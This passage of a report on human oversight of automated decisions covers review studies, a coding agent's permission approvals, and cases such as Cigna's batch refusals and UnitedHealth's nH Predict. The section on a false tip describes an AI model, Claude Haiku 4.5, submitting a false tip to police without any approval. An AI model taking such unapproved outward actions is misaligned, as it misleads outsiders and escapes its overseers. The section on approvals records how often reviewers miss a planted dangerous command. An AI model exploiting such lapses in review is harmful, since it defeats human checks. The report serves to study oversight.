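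- **No agreed standard.** Nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and taking the opposite view in another.

In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and other criteria | Among the most valued; made the work less monotonous |
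| Peer sharing | Let tutors post interesting conversations for one another | Among the most valued; created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Helpful, but tutors wanted it more often |
| Change to the assistant | Put recurring comments into its instructions, such as giving less revealing hints | Helpful, but tutors wanted continuous changes |
| Save for later | Stored a conversation for another time | Little discussed; one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
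| Messages to students | Let tutors correct a misunderstanding directly | Made interventions more targeted, but students couldn't reply |

After the changes, all but one of the tutors felt more competent at the task. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, and all but one rated their connection to other people the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing conversations may have made tutors notice how isolated the work still was. With eight people and about three weeks of use, the study is more useful for suggesting ideas than for showing what works.

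Faas and colleagues also measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. Bored reviewers plausibly miss more mistakes, but this study didn't test that.

An insurer could still borrow from it with little effort. For example, a reviewer who reports that the software skipped the last four pages of a fax should hear when the provider has fixed the fault. The filter that lets reviewers choose claims is harder to borrow, because they will pick the interesting ones and leave the dull ones waiting. No interface can make up for a missing standard. If managers haven't decided how much physiotherapy is enough when a patient stopped early because of pain, each reviewer will have to make up a rule.

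### Doctors who read a chatbot's report

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in two busy hospitals in western China. Their chatbot, PreA, questions patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The 111 specialists read their patients' reports just before each consultation and then made their own decisions.

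They spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. Consultations with patients who had used PreA alone took 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it.

Tao and colleagues tested whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's conclusions by comparing 576 sets of notes on patients who had used PreA with 300 on patients who hadn't. They trained a computer model to tell the two groups apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the recorded history, the examination, or the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

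There is good evidence that doctors didn't paste PreA's text into their notes, but Tao and colleagues had deliberately made copying difficult by showing doctors the report only on the patient's phone. A hospital that puts the same report next to an empty text box on the doctor's computer might get a different result.

The comparison is weaker evidence that PreA didn't influence the doctors' judgment. A doctor can accept a suggested diagnosis and write it up in the usual words, and counting diagnoses wouldn't reveal that one had replaced another. Doctors also seem to have used the suggestions. Of the 72 who rated PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

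Where doctors had made notes, PreA's reports agreed with them more than nine times out of ten. This could mean that PreA was usually right or that the doctors followed it. The doctors left about a quarter to a third of the relevant entries blank, and blank entries can't show whether PreA influenced the doctors.

Unlike the experiments with written cases, the trial used reports without planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong one. The doctors also had the patient in front of them, who could tell them, for example, that the pain was in the other knee. An insurance reviewer doesn't have that check unless they call the patient.

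### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Working with AI might also change how well people do without it. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

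Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused the fall, doctors would have found adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

Unlike the written-case experiments, the study followed experienced doctors through months of ordinary work with real patients. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, and they couldn't know how many adenomas there were to find. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations.

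van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but dispute what it means. They argue that people naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and can put the effort elsewhere, such as inspecting more of the bowel wall. On this view, the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They propose regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply published alongside their letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

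A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
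|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors had a significantly higher detection rate with AI. After the AI was removed, their rate was about the same as before they used it, adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate never changed significantly.

The Norwegian trial makes the Polish result look less likely to hold generally, but doesn't refute it. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. The trial wasn't randomised either, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.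 Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results didn't come from rival research groups.

Any loss of unaided skill would also weaken human review. One expert, commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, similarly said that human oversight becomes a problem if experts put less effort into their own decisions because AI is there.

### Developers who approve a coding agent's actions

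Some of the best records of human approvals come from software development. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs programs. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running each command.

Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole pieces of work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures don't measure the same thing, since people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake. Still, the figures suggest that users can be critical when they are given one important decision instead of dozens of mostly unimportant ones.

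Many users also remove the approval step. Anthropic found that 62% have at some point switched off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%.

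Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving each step. In this report's terms, they move from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. In a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

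Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

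Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Real users may also be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and wouldn't have been hurt by a deleted file. But the test used a clearly dangerous command, which should be easier to spot than a subtle one. Unlike most experiments, it also resembled daily use, because the one bad request came among many ordinary ones.

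### What a low override rate means

Approving 97% of outputs is the same as overriding 3% of them. In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, the override rate is:

ec + (1 − e)w

Very different combinations of the three produce the same rate. Here are three invented insurers, each with 1,000 proposed refusals and 30 overrides:

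| | Wrong refusals proposed | Corrected | Right refusals wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive reviewer | 30 | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 27 | 3 | 176 |
| Good software, reviewer who overrides almost at random | 30 | 4 | 26 | 52 |

A manager who sees only the 3% override rate can't tell these insurers apart. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the first reviewer could meet a higher target only by reversing correct refusals.

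Seeded errors distinguish the first insurer from the other two. If each insurer plants 50 errors, the first insurer's attentive reviewer should catch about 45, and the other two reviewers about 7 each. An expert has to check the 30 overrides at each of the other two insurers to tell them apart. At the second insurer, 27 were right, so its reviewer makes good decisions when they look closely, which is rare, while at the third only 4 were right.

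Together, these two checks also give an estimate of how bad the software is:

wrong outputs ≈ correct overrides ÷ share of seeded errors caught

For the first insurer, the formula gives 27 ÷ 0.90 = 30 wrong refusals. For the second, it gives 27 ÷ 0.14, or about 193, which is close to the true 200. Because the test used only 50 seeded errors, the second estimate could reasonably be anywhere from about 100 to 460. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the first insurer's total, so the test can still show which insurer has a serious problem. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the formula underestimates the number of wrong outputs, so low estimates deserve more suspicion than high ones.

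The seeded errors should also go where reviewers look least. An employer of the kind that concerns the ICO could write 50 strong applications from invented candidates, mark them red, and mix them with the real ones. If it planted errors among the green candidates instead, where managers already read every answer, it would learn very little about how managers reviewed the 9,500 people who got five seconds each.

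## Cases in which human review failed or was absent

When a wrong output harms somebody, journalists and courts sometimes reconstruct how the review failed. The reviewers in these cases failed for different reasons, and no court has yet decided whether the accusations against the two insurers are true. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Case | Who was meant to review | What power they had | State of the evidence |
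|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's batch refusals | Doctors employed by the insurer | Could approve or refuse, but signed in batches | Internal documents and former staff describe it; Cigna disputes the account |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Clinical staff and physicians | Disputed | Mostly allegations |
| Durham police's risk tool | Police officers | Could decide against the score | Observers report heavy influence, without figures |
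| 2020 UK exam grades | Outside advisers | Could comment but not change anything | Undisputed in outline |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Nobody had to approve it | None | Anthropic reported it |
| Strike on a school in Minab | Military staff | Unknown | Press reports; no official findings |

### Cigna's batch refusals

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refuses claims for routine tests. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks claims against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each test. If a claim doesn't match, the software proposes a refusal, and a doctor employed by Cigna signs it. PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, but the doctor has the same job as a person who reviews an AI system's proposed decisions.

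Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing the patients' records, and one former employee said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 15 years of full-time work at 15 minutes per file.

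This was human-in-the-loop review only in form. A doctor with authority to approve the claim had to sign before the refusal took effect, but one signature covered many patients, and the doctors saw no information that could have led them to decide differently.

One of the refusals involved Nick van Terheyden, a physician who had bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test is used to detect deficiencies. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second refusal suggests that a reviewer who has time to read the file can still decide badly by applying a senseless criterion.

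Cigna had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it expected would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If so, properly reviewing each claim would have cost more than refusing it saved. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

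Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody goes without care because these reviews happen after treatment. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who has just paid an unexpected $350 may well skip the next test. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company called the resulting lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

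### What the court has decided about Cigna

The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its process met this promise. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even provide oversight of the algorithm.

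This is probably the clearest US ruling so far that a signature alone doesn't make a decision a human one. But at this stage of a case the court assumes the patients' allegations are true, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

The court also ruled partly against the patients. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx had never processed insurance claims from three of the six, since each PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and they had received none. The patients suspected that Cigna hid its use of the system but had no evidence, so those three lost their legal claims about the review process. According to Cigna's answer, the court also dismissed all six patients' direct claims for unpaid benefits.

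The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two. They want to represent a larger class of patients. Under the schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides have until March 2027 to argue over whether they can. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

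### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients. According to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), the complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the prediction to decide when to stop paying for care.

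Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility that July, saying he could safely leave. He lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days, his wife won an appeal, and the company stopped again after 40.

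UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. Nobody has published figures on how long they spent on each patient, as ProPublica did for Cigna. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes the most serious allegation, which comes from an investigation by the health news site STAT. STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so clinicians with that target would have almost no room to depart from the projection, however carefully they read the file.

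UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says it uses the tool as a guide when telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure that has circulated widely. It is based on appeals, more than 90% of which patients won. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 200 of every 100,000 refused patients appeal and 180 win, nobody has checked the other 99,800 refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, although a high success rate on appeal is still a warning sign.

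A 2024 US Senate investigation provides better evidence of a change. It found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind the tool, in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). That fits the patients' account, but the rate doesn't show which refusals were wrong or whether the tool caused them.

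The judge found that federal law overrides several of the patients' claims, but he allowed the breach-of-contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinicians would decide coverage. The March 2026 order requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The order leaves for later the question of whether nH Predict actually decided coverage.

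The patients also argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because they paid for a clinician's judgment and didn't get it. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to this claim (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and had given the patients until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, considers the lawsuit one of the most important fights in US health insurance.

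Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers in such cases deny that software handled the claim, and that it can be difficult for patients to prove otherwise. A detailed case record, like the knee-scan reviewer's, would settle most of these disputes and protect an insurer whose clinicians had done their job.

### Durham's risk scores and the 2020 exam grades

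Two British public bodies also failed at oversight, but they needed different remedies.

In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool. It rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers decided whether to charge the suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. Officers had full authority to disagree with the rating, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says they frequently followed it, and calls this a classic case of automation bias.

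The evidence that Durham's officers deferred to the tool is thin. The EDPS gives no override rate, and part of its account is a concern that officers "might" rely on the tool too much. As in the VioGén audit, frequent agreement with the tool doesn't prove deference. Durham could have tested for deference by asking officers to rate some suspects before seeing the tool's rating.

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted their students' grades, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise them according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were affected most. An excellent student at a school with a poor record could lose a top grade because of how earlier students had done.

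The problem here was a lack of authority rather than deference. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so even an adviser who saw what was wrong could not have stopped the grades. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. After days of protest, the government abandoned the algorithm's A-level grades and let students have their teachers' grades instead.

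The exam advisers lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The Durham officers had it, so if they failed, the failure was in how they used it. Training about automation bias might have helped the officers, but it would not have helped the advisers, who needed a right to delay the results. An auditor who checked only whether people were involved would have missed this difference.

### A false tip that nobody had to approve

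In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. No person had to approve the tip before it was sent. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal work.

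The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of such actions minimal. But the company took about two months to find and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. Watching a system as it works is a safeguard only if someone notices the problem in time to act, and two months would have been far too late if the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it.

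Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A narrower remedy would be to require human approval for any step that reaches outsiders, such as submitting a form or sending an email. An agent may open hundreds of pages for every form it submits, so submissions could be few enough for a reviewer to read each one properly. Requiring approval for every page would be worse, because in Anthropic's own test of its coding agent, people caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones.

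### The strike on a school in Minab

Much less is known about the deadliest case. On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel went to war with Iran, and Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

- **Press reports.** Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* draws on reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.
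- **Company statements.** Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).
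- **Official findings.** The Pentagon had released none by 26 November.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. It is also unclear what the person who approved the strike could see. Amodei's statement doesn't settle much, because a person made the final decision at Cigna too, in the sense that a doctor signed.

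### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. Elish points out that they had little practice at flying by hand because of automation, and that they had to take over at an especially difficult moment.

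A claims reviewer could end up in the same position if the insurer blamed them for a refusal they signed after the software lost part of the fax. Green objects to oversight rules partly because of this danger.

Cigna's doctors fit the pattern only partly. They didn't design PxDx or decide how many claims would reach them, but a doctor who signs 60,000 refusals in a month knows they haven't read the files. They could have refused to sign, though they might have lost their jobs. The lawsuit is also against the company instead of the doctors, though ProPublica named several of them.

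### Why name a responsible reviewer at all

If no one person is responsible for a refusal, everyone involved can assume somebody else checked it. The software team relies on the clinician, the clinician relies on the software, and the manager relies on both. Naming one reviewer prevents this. It also gives the patient's doctor someone to call and the reviewer a reason to object when the workload makes careful reading impossible.

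This is compatible with Elish's argument if the reviewer is held responsible only for what they controlled. The reviewer should be responsible for opening the file, applying the criteria sensibly and reporting faults. The insurer should be responsible for the workload, the targets and the software, and should name a senior manager who answers for them. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, an investigator should first ask whether a competent reviewer could have caught the mistake with the time and documents available.

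A doctor usually can't escape a malpractice claim by saying that the software recommended the treatment. Price, Gerke and Cohen explain in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US courts would generally ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. Doctors are likely to be liable if they injure a patient by following wrong AI advice that departs from that standard, but generally not if they reject unusual advice that was right. This gives them a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

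A doctor who signs refusals for an insurer faces less risk. The doctor has usually not treated the patient, which makes a malpractice claim difficult. For people insured through an employer, ERISA also blocks many lawsuits under state law. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that patients could not use a Texas law to sue their health plans over refusals that they said had injured them. Medical boards can sometimes act against these doctors. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation.

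The doctor who examines the patient therefore carries more legal risk than the insurer's doctor who overrules that decision remotely. This seems backwards if lawmakers want the insurer's doctor to read the file. Making individual reviewers easier to sue would risk creating the crumple zone that Elish describes, with reviewers blamed for the effects of a pace the insurer sets. Holding the insurer liable, with professional discipline for doctors who knowingly sign without reading the file, would put more of the pressure on the insurer, which can change the reviewers' working conditions.

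### Why case reports can't show how often review fails

Case reports are good evidence of how human review can fail. A single exam-grading scandal was enough to show that advisers without power can't protect the people affected. The account of PxDx shows how an insurer could require a doctor's signature on every refusal without any doctor reading the files. Deployers can check their own processes for the same weaknesses without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

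These cases came to light because something went badly wrong, an employee talked or a patient persisted with an appeal. Van Terheyden was a physician who disputed a $350 bill for months, and most people would have paid it. Quieter failures of the same kind may never become public. Successes are even less visible, because newspapers don't report that a reviewer found a physiotherapist's letter in the file and approved a scan. Counting scandals could therefore make human review look either better or worse than it is.

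Even Cigna's internal figures, which are unusually detailed, don't show how many refusals were wrong. The 300,000 refusals included 15,000 mistakes if the PxDx list was right 95% of the time, and 60,000 if it was right 80% of the time. To estimate the actual number, somebody would have to read the files that the doctors didn't open for a random sample of the refusals.
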